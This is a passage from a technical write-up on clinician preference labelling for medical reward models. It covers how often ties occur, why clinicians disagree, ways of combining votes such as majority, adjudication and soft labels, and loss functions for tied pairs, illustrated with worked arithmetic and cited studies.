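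The model also predicts that ties become more common as answers improve. If a developer cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%, the share of decisive pairs falls from 42% to 18%. Collecting the same number of decisive pairs then takes more than twice as many comparisons.

**Unequal models.** If the two models have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes:

tie rate = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

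This falls below 50% only if one model is wrong more than half the time and the other less than half. Lin and colleagues provide realistic numbers. Their pathologists found errors in 16.8% of the reports by Qwen2, 45.6% of those by Llama 3.1 and 92.8% of those by Gemma 2. If those errors were independent, the formula predicts:

| Models compared | Both wrong | Both right | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
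| Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 | 8% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 42% | 4% | 46% |
| Qwen2 and Gemma 2 | 16% | 6% | 22% |

The first two predicted tie rates are similar, but most ties between Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 would be between two good reports, while most ties between Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 would be between two faulty ones. The actual tie rates may differ because the pathologists could rank one faulty report above another, and because the errors they counted included stray Chinese characters and irrelevant text as well as clinical mistakes.

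Mistakes in two answers to the same question are rarely independent, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose answers are wrong 10% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of 30%. The tie rates for the two halves are 82% and 50%, which average 66%. If every question had a 30% error rate, the tie rate would be 58%.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the benchmark questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more strongly correlated, so using models from two leading companies doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

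Errors that appear in both answers are particularly hard to catch in pairwise comparison. A clinician who reads two answers side by side tends to look at where they differ, and so may miss a shared mistake, record a tie and assume that both answers are right.

**Errors of different sizes.** Clinicians can pick a winner between two imperfect answers if one has a worse error, which lowers the tie rate. In the Quark blind test, physicians found 8 severe and 30 mild correctness errors in 100 answers for the adaptive version, and 15 severe and 31 mild ones for the equal-weight version. These counts allow a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that no answer had more than one of these errors and that the errors were independent. If only severe errors counted, the two versions would tie on 79% of cases. If mild errors also counted, but less than severe ones, they would tie on 44%.

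The actual figure was 53%. For the version with extra instruction tuning, the same calculation gives 78% and 44%, and the actual figure was 46%. The close match is partly luck, because the physicians also considered qualities other than correctness. But the calculation shows how much the tie rate depends on whether mild errors count.

Ties should therefore become more common as models improve, unless developers move to harder questions or clinicians start to count smaller errors. A rising tie rate during a long project may reflect better models rather than less effort from annotators.

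### If a difference has to be large enough to notice

Many answers can't be sorted into right and wrong. An alternative model gives each answer a quality on a continuous scale. The clinician perceives the true difference in quality plus some random error of judgement, and declares a tie if the result is smaller than a threshold, τ (tau):

tie if |true difference + judgement noise| < τ

TrueSkill, a rating system designed to match players on Xbox Live, has a similar threshold called a draw margin. Tang and colleagues tested TrueSkill and three other rating systems on their chatbot votes.

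Suppose that true differences and judgement noise both follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, perceived differences have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, about 52% of pairs are ties. Changing one number at a time gives quite different rates:

| Standard deviation of true differences | Standard deviation of judgement noise | Threshold τ | Tie rate |
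|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 35% |

A dataset made by running one model twice probably resembles the first row, because the two answers are usually close in quality. The versions in the Quark blind test were also closely related. Answers from a varied group of models are more like the second row.

Halving the threshold cuts the tie rate from 52% to 28%, even though the answers and the clinician's knowledge stay the same. Putting a few worked examples next to the form's definition of a tie should make clinicians' thresholds more similar.

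The last row is less intuitive. Noisier judgements produce fewer ties, because random error makes equal answers look different. A low tie rate is therefore no proof of careful work. The orthopaedic surgeons in Nagar and colleagues' study recorded almost no ties and typically took between 13 and 18 seconds to decide. (A clinician who chooses "tie" whenever unsure would have the opposite effect, which the model leaves out.)

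Noise also produces some ties between answers that really differ. In the first row, the true difference exceeds the threshold in about a fifth of the ties. In the second row, ties are less common, but the true difference exceeds the threshold in more than a third of them.

#### One model or two

Pairing a strong model with a weak one changes the average difference as well as the spread. Suppose the strong model's answers are 1 point better on average and the other numbers stay as in the first row. The tie rate falls from 52% to 22%, but the strong model wins 76% of all pairs and the weak one only 2%. A reward model could then predict 98% of the winners from the strong model's style alone.

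Smaller gaps between models have much less effect. If the standard deviation of true differences is 1, a gap of half a point between the models' averages lowers the tie rate only from 35% to 31%. This may explain why Tang and colleagues found, in the Chatbot Arena data, that draws were about as common between closely rated models as between others, and only slightly rarer in the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* did find more ties between closely matched models. The two findings are compatible if most gaps between models are small compared with the variation between individual answers.

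Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The rating systems also predicted votes slightly better when the researchers ignored draws while updating the models' ratings. A draw may therefore be better evidence that the question is easy or objective than that the two models are equally good.

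These were votes by the general public on many topics, so the percentages won't apply to medicine. But the right-or-wrong model predicts the same pattern, since both answers to an easy question are usually correct. A medical dataset full of questions such as "What are the symptoms of flu?" will contain many ties even if the models differ greatly on difficult cases.

### Six reasons for a tie

The arithmetic predicts how many ties to expect, but a developer also needs to find out why the clinician chose "tie".

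| Reason | Example | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are right | Both tell a healthy adult that it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol, within the dose limits | Is each answer acceptable for this patient? |
| Both answers are wrong | Both suggest aspirin for a child with chickenpox, which can lead to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness | Is each answer acceptable for this patient? |
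| The errors are equally serious | Asked what to avoid while taking warfarin, one answer leaves out ibuprofen and the other leaves out the antibiotic metronidazole. Both drugs can cause serious bleeding in combination with warfarin | What is the worst error in each answer, and which could do more harm? |
| The treatments differ but both are acceptable | For moderate depression, one answer recommends cognitive behavioural therapy and the other an antidepressant | Do the answers recommend different things, and would you accept either? |
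| The question leaves out a fact about the patient | One answer suggests trimethoprim for a bladder infection and the other nitrofurantoin. The choice can depend on pregnancy and kidney function, which the question doesn't mention | Would another fact about the patient make one answer better? Which fact? |
| The clinician can't tell | A dermatologist has to compare two chemotherapy schedules | Do you know enough about this topic to judge? |

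A reward model should give both answers the same score in only some of these pairs. These include the advice on painkillers, the two treatments for depression and the two answers about warfarin, although both warfarin answers should score lower than one that mentions both drugs. The aspirin answers are also equal, but a developer needs to know that they are dangerous before using either as an example of a good answer.

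The bladder infection comparison isn't a true tie, because one antibiotic may be clearly better for the actual patient. The developer can write several versions of the question, such as one where the woman is eight weeks pregnant and one where she has poor kidney function. One answer may then be better in each version, and a reward model trained on them can learn which facts matter. The chemotherapy comparison isn't a tie at all and should go to an oncologist.

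Clinicians shouldn't have to answer six extra questions for every pair. Marking each answer as acceptable or unacceptable first already separates two good answers from two bad ones, so after a tie, a single question could cover the rest:

> Why is there no winner? (a) The answers give the same advice. (b) The advice differs, but I would accept either. (c) Both answers have errors that are about equally serious. (d) The better answer depends on a fact that the question doesn't give. Which fact? (e) I don't know enough about this topic.

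Nagar and colleagues also plan to ask a follow-up question only after a tie. This saves time, but a tired clinician might pick a winner to avoid the question. When the clinician picks a winner, the form should therefore ask an equally short question, such as "What is your main reason for preferring this answer?"

The last option probably explains few ties when clinicians know the subject (under 2% of comparisons in *MedSonor* were unjudgeable), but many more when they work outside their specialty, as the CLEVER raters did.

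None of the tie rates in the first table is broken down by reason, so a developer has to measure how common each reason is. If a reason accounts for 10% of ties, a pilot with 200 ties would be enough to estimate its share to within about 4 percentage points.

### Choosing pairs that are less likely to tie

The right response to ties depends on their cause. If most come from missing facts or from clinicians working outside their field, rewriting the questions or reassigning the work is better than choosing different pairs. If both answers are often wrong, the developer needs at least one better answer for each question, perhaps written by a physician. Choosing different pairs makes most sense when clinicians spend much of their time confirming that both answers to an easy question are good.

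**Harder questions** can reduce ties. In the right-or-wrong model, raising the error rate from 10% to 50% cuts ties from 82% to 50%. But the dataset then no longer resembles what users ask. A reward model trained mostly on rare diseases may score answers about colds and rashes badly, and those may be most of the answers it scores.

To reduce ties, a developer can generate several answers from one model and pair two that differ most. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly 10% of the time and its errors are independent. Two random answers will include one right and one wrong answer only 18% of the time, but eight answers will include at least one of each 57% of the time. The developer can then look for two that recommend different treatments or doses. Both answers come from the same model, so clinicians can't use its style to guess which is better, as they can when a strong model's answer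 is paired with a weak model's.

This method overrepresents errors. If every selected pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, half the answers in the dataset are wrong, compared with 10% in normal use. That is acceptable for learning to rank answers, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how often the model makes mistakes. Selecting for different treatments will also bring in more pairs in which both treatments are acceptable, so the tie rate may fall less than calculated.

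An AI judge can remove likely ties cheaply, but the pairs that remain depend heavily on which judge is used. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) had several AI models score two answers to each of 120 health questions. GPT-6 Sol gave both answers the same total on 17 questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 46, so discarding the tied pairs would remove 14% of the data with the first judge and 38% with the second.

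Equal scores can also hide differences that the same judge would find by comparing the answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a non-medical study, an AI judge gave the same score to 67% of pairs when it scored answers one at a time, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Among 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but where the reference measure favoured one answer, direct comparison picked the favoured answer in 78.5%. A filter should therefore compare the two answers directly, preferably in both orders, since a judge that changes its verdict with the order probably has no firm basis for choosing.

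Even a good filter can discard tied pairs that clinicians should review. If an AI judge makes the same mistake as the models that wrote the answers, it will rate both answers correct when a clinician might have found both wrong. The filter then removes the pair before any clinician reads it. These are the errors that developers most need clinicians to find, because automated checks miss them.

Discarding ties after clinicians have labelled them is also a form of selection. Xu and colleagues point out that the remaining training pairs are mostly easy to tell apart, and that reward models trained on them are weaker at judging pairs that are nearly equal.

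A developer who selects pairs by any of these methods should also send clinicians a random sample of unselected pairs. If the tie rate is near 50%, a sample of 1,000 pairs estimates it with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer can also use the sample to test the reward model on ordinary pairs and to see what the filter removed. If clinicians find dangerous errors in random pairs that the filter would have discarded as ties, the developer should change the filter before paying for more labels.

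## When clinicians disagree: telling error from ambiguity and combining the labels

Clinicians who see a real difference between two answers can still choose different winners. One of them may have made a mistake, which more votes can correct, or both choices may be defensible, in which case more votes only show how opinion divides. Clinicians may also apply different standards or make different assumptions about a missing patient detail. Any of these causes can produce the same votes in the dataset, such as two for A and one for B.

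### How much clinicians disagree, task by task

Lyu and colleagues' three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of their preference pairs. Other studies measured agreement on different tasks. In Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians decided whether one answer met one criterion, and they split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians marked the wrong steps in chains of medical reasoning. In Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged short answers to exam questions for the MedQADE benchmark. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether a model had responded appropriately to a question that lacked information.

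| Study | Question for each judgement | Physicians per item | Agreement between two | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Which answer is better? | 3 | About 70% | 0.47 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does the answer meet this criterion? | Usually 2 | About 78% | About 0.4, calculated from the published rates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Is this step wrong? | 2 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Is this short answer correct? | 10, on 200 questions | 84.1% | 0.61 |
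| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | Is this response appropriate? | 2 | 74% | 0.47 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, partly because kappa depends heavily on how often raters use each label. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a dataset of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each accepted 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Two people who accepted 95% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is −0.01. Two other measures of agreement, which handle chance differently, are 0.81 and 0.89 for the same votes. The raters may have judged well, but there are too few rejections to tell.

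The tasks also gave physicians different amounts of help. In MedPRMBench, AI models had inserted the errors, and both physicians saw the system's proposed labels. An accepted proposal counted as the physician's own judgement, so two physicians who accepted the same proposal agreed on every step. The kappa of 0.69 is therefore probably higher than it would have been if both had labelled the steps without seeing the proposals. Philipp and colleagues' physicians saw a reference answer for guidance, while Lyu and colleagues describe no such aid for their preference votes.

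### What explains the disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model to 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The model gives each physician a level of leniency and each criterion a level of difficulty. The remaining variation belongs to the individual case, meaning one answer judged on one criterion.

| Source | Share of the variation in labels | Typical effect on the pass rate |
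|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | About 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 15.8% | About 17 percentage points |
| Unexplained | 81.8% | |

Strict and lenient graders therefore account for little of the variation. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% is the unexplained share of all variation in the labels, so it includes differences between good and bad answers that both physicians recognised, as well as disagreement. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, which gives about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation, and more than a quarter of the unexplained part isn't disagreement.

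Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled disagreement and found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. No two medical specialties differed reliably in disagreement. They then tried to predict which pairs would divide clinicians. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, predictions from features such as answer length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58, and predictions from a numerical representation of the full text scored 0.485. With tools like these, a developer can't identify the divisive pairs in advance and has to collect at least two votes per pair to find them.

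Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured quality, which was by the share of physicians who passed an answer. When half of them passed it, they disagreed by definition. A version of the analysis that reduced this overlap between quality and disagreement explained 3% of disagreement.

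#### Missing facts and genuine ambiguity

The most useful result for a developer comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who compared disagreement in 8,526 cases across tags for uncertainty. Physicians had assigned these tags to HealthBench questions in a separate exercise, marking whether anything was uncertain and whether more information could resolve it.

| Tag on the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
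|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the number of disagreements per agreement, so the odds ratio of 2.55 is 28/72 divided by 13.2/86.8. Missing context or unclear wording roughly doubled the rate of disagreement, while genuine ambiguity had no measurable effect. A second set of tags shows a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough. A developer can repair questions like the mammogram one, which leaves out the woman's country and BRCA status, by adding the missing facts.

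Exactly two physicians judged the answer in 94.1% of cases, so nearly every split is one against one. Such a split can't show whether one physician was an outlier or the whole profession is divided. The uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the disagreement. The published comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and criteria explain at least as much of the disagreement as the tags do. If underspecified questions came with harder criteria, the criteria could account for some of the doubling.

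No physician judged the same case twice, either, so we can't tell from the data whether a label was a slip or a settled opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The CLEVER raters, by contrast, mostly repeated their own labels but hardly agreed with each other about factuality.

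HealthBench physicians also judged whether an answer met a criterion instead of choosing between answers, which probably matters most when a question is genuinely ambiguous. Two physicians who would recommend different treatments can still agree that an answer admits the evidence is mixed, but they would vote differently if they had to pick a treatment. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 physicians, most or all of them in the United States, to choose between two medically reasonable options in 50 dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Kappa was 0.24, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

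The researchers designed these cases to set medical values against each other and rule out an obvious compromise, so ordinary questions should divide physicians less. But choosing between two answers is closer to the task in these cases than to checking a criterion. The odds ratio of 1.01 doesn't show that genuine ambiguity is harmless in preference pairs.

Differences in strictness can also matter more than HealthBench's 2.4% suggests when only two clinicians label the responses. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one clinician accepted 52% of the 50 responses and the other accepted 70%. They disagreed on 13, and the acceptance rates imply that the same clinician was more lenient on 11 of those. Random slips would have split more evenly. The two probably differed over how open a response must be about what is unknown, which a clearer instruction would do more to settle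 than a third clinician's vote.

### The same votes under two explanations

If three physicians each choose A or B, they either all agree or split two to one. The share of unanimous pairs is then the only evidence of why they disagree, and the 55.2% that Lyu and colleagues report fits two very different explanations.

**Mistakes only.** Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each physician finds it independently with probability p. The three agree if they are all right or all wrong:

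p³ + (1 − p)³ = 0.552

This gives p = 0.82. The majority is right if at least two of the three are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 91%. A unanimous label is right 99% of the time and a two-to-one label 82%.

**Ambiguity only.** Suppose instead that 40% of the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and that on the other 60% each physician is equally likely to choose either answer. Three physicians choosing at random all agree a quarter of the time, so the unanimous share is 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 55%. A majority vote still gives a label to every pair they disagree on, but the majority of another three physicians would choose the other answer half the time. More than a quarter of the unanimous labels also reflect chance agreement.

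If the first explanation is correct, a developer can train on majority labels and expect about 9% of them to be wrong, but if the second is correct, 60% of the labels are arbitrary.

Neither calculation quite fits the published kappa of 0.47, which is higher than it would be with two options used about equally often. A third option, such as a tie, could explain the difference. If physicians chose it in 7% of votes and divided the rest evenly between A and B, chance agreement would be about 44% and kappa would be 0.47. Lyu and colleagues don't describe a third option, so the two-option arithmetic is only an approximation.

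Ordinary users' votes matched the physicians' 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this lower match to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, but a difference in accuracy could also explain it. By the same arithmetic, if physicians pick the better answer 82% of the time and users pick it 69% of the time, they would match on about 62% of pairs even if both groups wanted the same thing. Users who asked about their own health may also have known facts that the physicians could not see.

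#### Data that would tell mistakes from ambiguity

Two more votes per pair would help, because the two explanations predict different splits among five physicians:

| Split | Mistakes only | Ambiguity only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 36% | 44% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 19% |
| 3 to 2 | 22% | 37% |

Lone dissenters are common if physicians make occasional mistakes, and much rarer if each pair is either clear or splits physicians evenly. A sample of 200 pairs is enough to tell these two cases apart. The 400 extra votes would cost $5,000, at five minutes per vote and $150 an hour.

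When physicians split evenly on a pair, they may hold firm, opposing opinions, or they may have no opinion and be guessing. More votes can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to show the same physicians the same pairs again a few weeks later. Those who were guessing will repeat their choice about half the time, and their pairs are ties. Those with firm opinions, like the clinicians in Ohio and Leeds, will nearly always repeat theirs. The developer should then look for the fact that divides them, and can test that explanation by adding the fact to the question and asking again.

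Philipp and colleagues published data from ten physicians who judged the same answers to 200 questions, and these real votes allow a rough test of whether disagreement comes from error or ambiguity. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time. If independent mistakes caused all the disagreement, each physician would be right about 91% of the time and would match the consensus of the other nine about as often, because that consensus would almost always be right. If all the disagreement came from evenly divided answers, a physician would match the consensus only as often as a single colleague, or 84% of the time. Physicians actually matched the consensus 88.3% of the time, with a 95% interval from 86.7% to 89.8%.

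The result lies between the two predictions, so only some of the disagreement behaves like independent mistakes. These were exam questions with one blank and an accepted answer, while open-ended preference pairs leave more room for ambiguity.

Neither explanation covers mistakes that physicians share. Suppose that 60% of physicians still follow an outdated guideline. A majority of three will then choose the wrong answer 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. Since adding votes makes the wrong label more likely, someone has to check the current guideline.

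### What each way of combining labels does to hard cases

Before combining votes, a developer should remove those that don't reflect a real judgement. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 of 41 scenarios as "comparable", most of them outside gastroenterology. The paper attributes this to limited expertise, not to a real conflict of opinion.

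The next table applies several rules to the two explanations of Lyu and colleagues' votes. It assumes that a senior physician is right 90% of the time when the first two disagree.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels that are right, mistakes only | Labels from evenly divided pairs, ambiguity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 91% | 60% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 95% | 60% |
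| Two physicians, senior settles splits | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Only pairs with three identical votes | 55% | 99% | 27% |
| Only pairs with five identical votes | 36% to 44% | Over 99% | 9% |

#### Majority vote

A majority vote corrects independent mistakes well, but it gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote. When a pair is ambiguous, that label trains the reward model to treat the less popular of two defensible answers as wrong.

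Averaging clinicians' scores reduces their independent errors but doesn't remove the errors they share. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, reports a reliability of 0.27 for one clinician's overall quality score and 0.53 for the average of three. This rise follows from a formula that assumes the clinicians' errors are independent, so it isn't evidence that the average was closer to the truth.

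For clinical accuracy, the reliability of a single clinician's score was only 0.09. The same formula gives 0.22 for three clinicians, and a developer would need about 42 to reach 0.8. Reliability may be low partly because the responses differed little in accuracy, but even then, three votes are a weak basis for choosing a winner.

#### A senior adjudicator

An adjudicator can classify disagreements as well as resolve them. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of oncologists answer 500 questions from the records of 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The oncologists agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements and sorted them by type. The team then kept most of the disputed questions (28.6% of the full set) and excluded the rest (6.2%).

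Of the 143 disputed questions that the team kept, 56 had interchangeable answers and 52 had differences with no clinical importance. Only 12 involved a clinically significant disagreement. Without this sorting, a developer would see only that the experts disagreed on more than a third of the questions.

Adjudicated labels can still be wrong. Moll and colleagues later tested an AI system whose answers differed fully or partly from the experts' labels on 115 questions. The same haematologist judged the label wrong on 11 of these and both answers defensible on 39.

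If an adjudicator of preference pairs can only choose A or B, the reward model learns one senior physician's opinion on every ambiguous case. It is better to ask what caused the dispute, after the adjudicator has read both sides' reasons:

| What the adjudicator finds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| One side missed an error or used old guidance | Correct the label and record the source |
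| The answer depends on a missing fact | Add the fact to the question and collect new votes |
| Both choices are defensible | Record a tie or the division of votes, not a winner |
| The clinicians read the instructions differently | Clarify the instructions and relabel the affected pairs |

#### Extra votes

MedQADE resolved disagreements with an extra vote instead of a senior ruling. For 3,600 questions, two physicians each judged five models' answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. If at least one of the five answers had no majority, a tenth physician independently judged all five. This settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved answers. Including the 200 questions that all ten physicians judged, 374 of 19,000 answers ended without a consensus.

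When the first two physicians disagreed about an answer, the tenth physician's vote alone decided the label. This made the labels on disputed answers more dependent on one physician, although Philipp and colleagues write that the design reduced such dependence. If the tenth physician was unusually strict, those labels would be too, and a reward model could learn that strictness. Giving the deciding vote to a different physician each time would spread the risk.

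The extra votes also created 120 new ties. These must have been answers that only one of the first two physicians had judged, because one more vote can't tie a two-to-nothing result. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, where votes were most needed.

An AI model's consistency can be misleading when the model is used as a cheap source of deciding votes. Chandak and colleagues put each of their dilemmas to 12 models ten times. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and the rare changes in its recommendation were almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were. A model would therefore give a firm answer on most ambiguous pairs, and that answer would reflect its own priorities.

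#### Dropping disputed items

A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs gets cleaner labels but loses many hard cases. The rule also becomes stricter as more clinicians vote. Even if every pair has a right answer and clinicians only make independent mistakes, the rule keeps 55% of pairs with three votes and 36% with five.

*UltraMedical* shows how unclear such a filter can be. Zhang and colleagues kept 777 of the 1,000 pairs in their test set and say that at least two of three experts agreed on each. But when three people choose between two answers, at least two always agree. If all three experts judged every pair, the other 223 must have been removed for other reasons, such as skipped judgements or two wrong answers. Annotators were told to skip a pair if they lacked the knowledge to judge it or if the question or answers contained errors, so the filter removed questions that were hard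 for these particular experts as well as faulty ones.

The annotation screen also showed GPT-4's score and explanation for each answer, so the experts' judgements were not independent of GPT-4. The experts overruled it on 21% of retained pairs, and would probably have disagreed with it more often if they had not seen its scores and explanations.

More troublingly, Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, which excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. Some of those corrections were no doubt wrong, but when a physician catches an error that the models miss, this rule discards information that no model could supply. A second physician should instead check the corrections that the models reject.

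Filtering out disputed items does the least harm when the developer keeps them in a separate file and reports how many there were. A test set made only of items on which clinicians readily agreed also makes the reward model look more accurate than it is.

#### Soft labels

Soft labels keep the disputed pairs and record how the votes divided. If q is the share of clinicians who chose A, and P is the probability that the reward model gives to A, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes:

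loss = −q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

For a two-to-one vote in favour of A, q is 0.67. The loss is lowest when P is also 0.67, a score gap of 0.69. With a majority label, q is 1 and training keeps pushing the gap wider. Soft labels need no special software, because entering the three votes as separate training examples, each with a third of the usual weight, gives the same loss as the soft label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a review of collective decision-making in AI, notes that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings.

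The case for soft labels is strongest when the minority's view is reasonable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single reward model trained in the standard way reduces disagreement to the majority's view. It proposes a small group of reward models, built so that the share of models scoring answer A above answer B matches the share of people who prefer A. If clinicians disagreed about whether to recommend therapy or an antidepressant for moderate depression, this would preserve both opinions.

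Soft labels are less suitable when a disagreement comes from a medical mistake. If one of three physicians overlooks a tenfold dosing error, a soft label trains the reward model to give the dangerous answer a one-third chance of being preferred. Halpern and colleagues themselves accept that a common standard may be reasonable for goals such as safety. A developer should therefore correct clear errors first and use soft labels for the disagreements that remain.

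A soft label also can't show why the votes divided. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. An evenly divided vote between two treatments and a pair that nobody can tell apart both end up with equal scores. Their alternative gives each answer two numbers, an average score and a spread that represents uncertainty about it:

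P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

Here m is the average, v is the variance (the square of the spread) and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A difference of 1 between the averages with a spread of 1 for each answer gives 76%, and so does a difference of 2 with a spread of 2. Pairwise votes alone therefore can't determine both the difference and the spread.

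Fang and colleagues solve this with labels that show whether each answer meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one. The labels came from other reward models and AI judges, and the method was tested on general-purpose data. In medicine, clinicians could supply the labels by marking each answer as dangerous, acceptable or good before comparing the two.

Three votes give only a rough estimate of how opinion in a profession is divided. If 90% of physicians would choose A, three of them will split two to one in favour of A 24% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, that split will occur 38% of the time. Whatever label they use for training, developers should store each vote with the clinician's specialty, country and reason, because individual votes can't be recovered from a majority label. With the votes stored, they can later calculate a majority or soft label,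 or apply a stricter filter.

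## Training a reward model on data that contains ties

After a developer has corrected mistakes, added missing facts and removed abstentions, many pairs are still tied. The standard Bradley–Terry loss can't use these pairs, but several other losses can. Training with these losses makes a reward model give equal answers more similar scores. There is much less evidence that it makes the model better at picking the more correct answer, and the Quark team's medical results are mixed.

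### Five ways to treat a tie

Let d be the score gap, s(A) − s(B), and let σ(x) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is then σ(d), and a pair that A won has the loss −ln σ(d). For a tied pair, the developer has five main choices:

| Method | Loss for a tied pair | What training does to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the tie | None | Nothing |
| Force a winner | −ln σ(d) if A is picked, −ln σ(−d) if B is | Moves it in favour of the answer picked |
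| Give each answer half a win | −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d) | Pulls it towards zero |
| Penalise the gap | d² | Pulls it towards zero, harder the larger it is |
| Model the tie | −ln P(tie) | Pulls it towards zero |

Wang and colleagues discarded pairs without a clear winner when they built HelpSteer2-Preference. They dropped the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero and the 10% with widely varying judgements, and they ignored every judgement that neither answer was valid. That left 7,118 pairs. Most of this is sensible, since the 22% were disagreements and not ties. But in medicine, ignoring the "neither valid" judgements would remove the clearest evidence from clinicians that an answer is bad.

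Requiring clinicians to pick a winner even when two answers seem tied keeps every pair in the training data. Random picks add noise but cancel out on average. If clinicians tend to pick the longer answer, though, the reward model learns to favour length.

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer has the same average effect as picking a winner at random, but without the noise. This is a soft label that splits the votes evenly. Chatbot Arena ranks models in a similar way, counting each tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

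*EditReward* (2025) describes a reward model for image editing. When each image is better in a different respect, it enters the tied pair twice in the training data, with opposite winners. If the reward model gives each answer a single score, this is equivalent to counting the half-win loss twice. For a medical pair in which A is more correct and B more complete, labelling correctness and completeness separately would preserve more information.

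The squared gap is the simplest penalty, but its slope grows without limit as the gap widens. At a gap of 6, the slope is 12, while the slope of the half-win loss never exceeds 0.5. A few mislabelled ties with large gaps could therefore dominate training unless the developer gives the penalty a small weight or caps it.

### Giving ties their own probability

The last method replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with one that has three outcomes. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the best-known version in 1967:

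P(A wins) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + θ exp(s(B)))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(s(A)) exp(s(B)) / [(exp(s(A)) + θ exp(s(B))) × (θ exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))]

Swapping A and B in the first formula gives the probability that B wins. The parameter θ (theta) is at least 1 and describes how readily annotators declare a tie. When θ = 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

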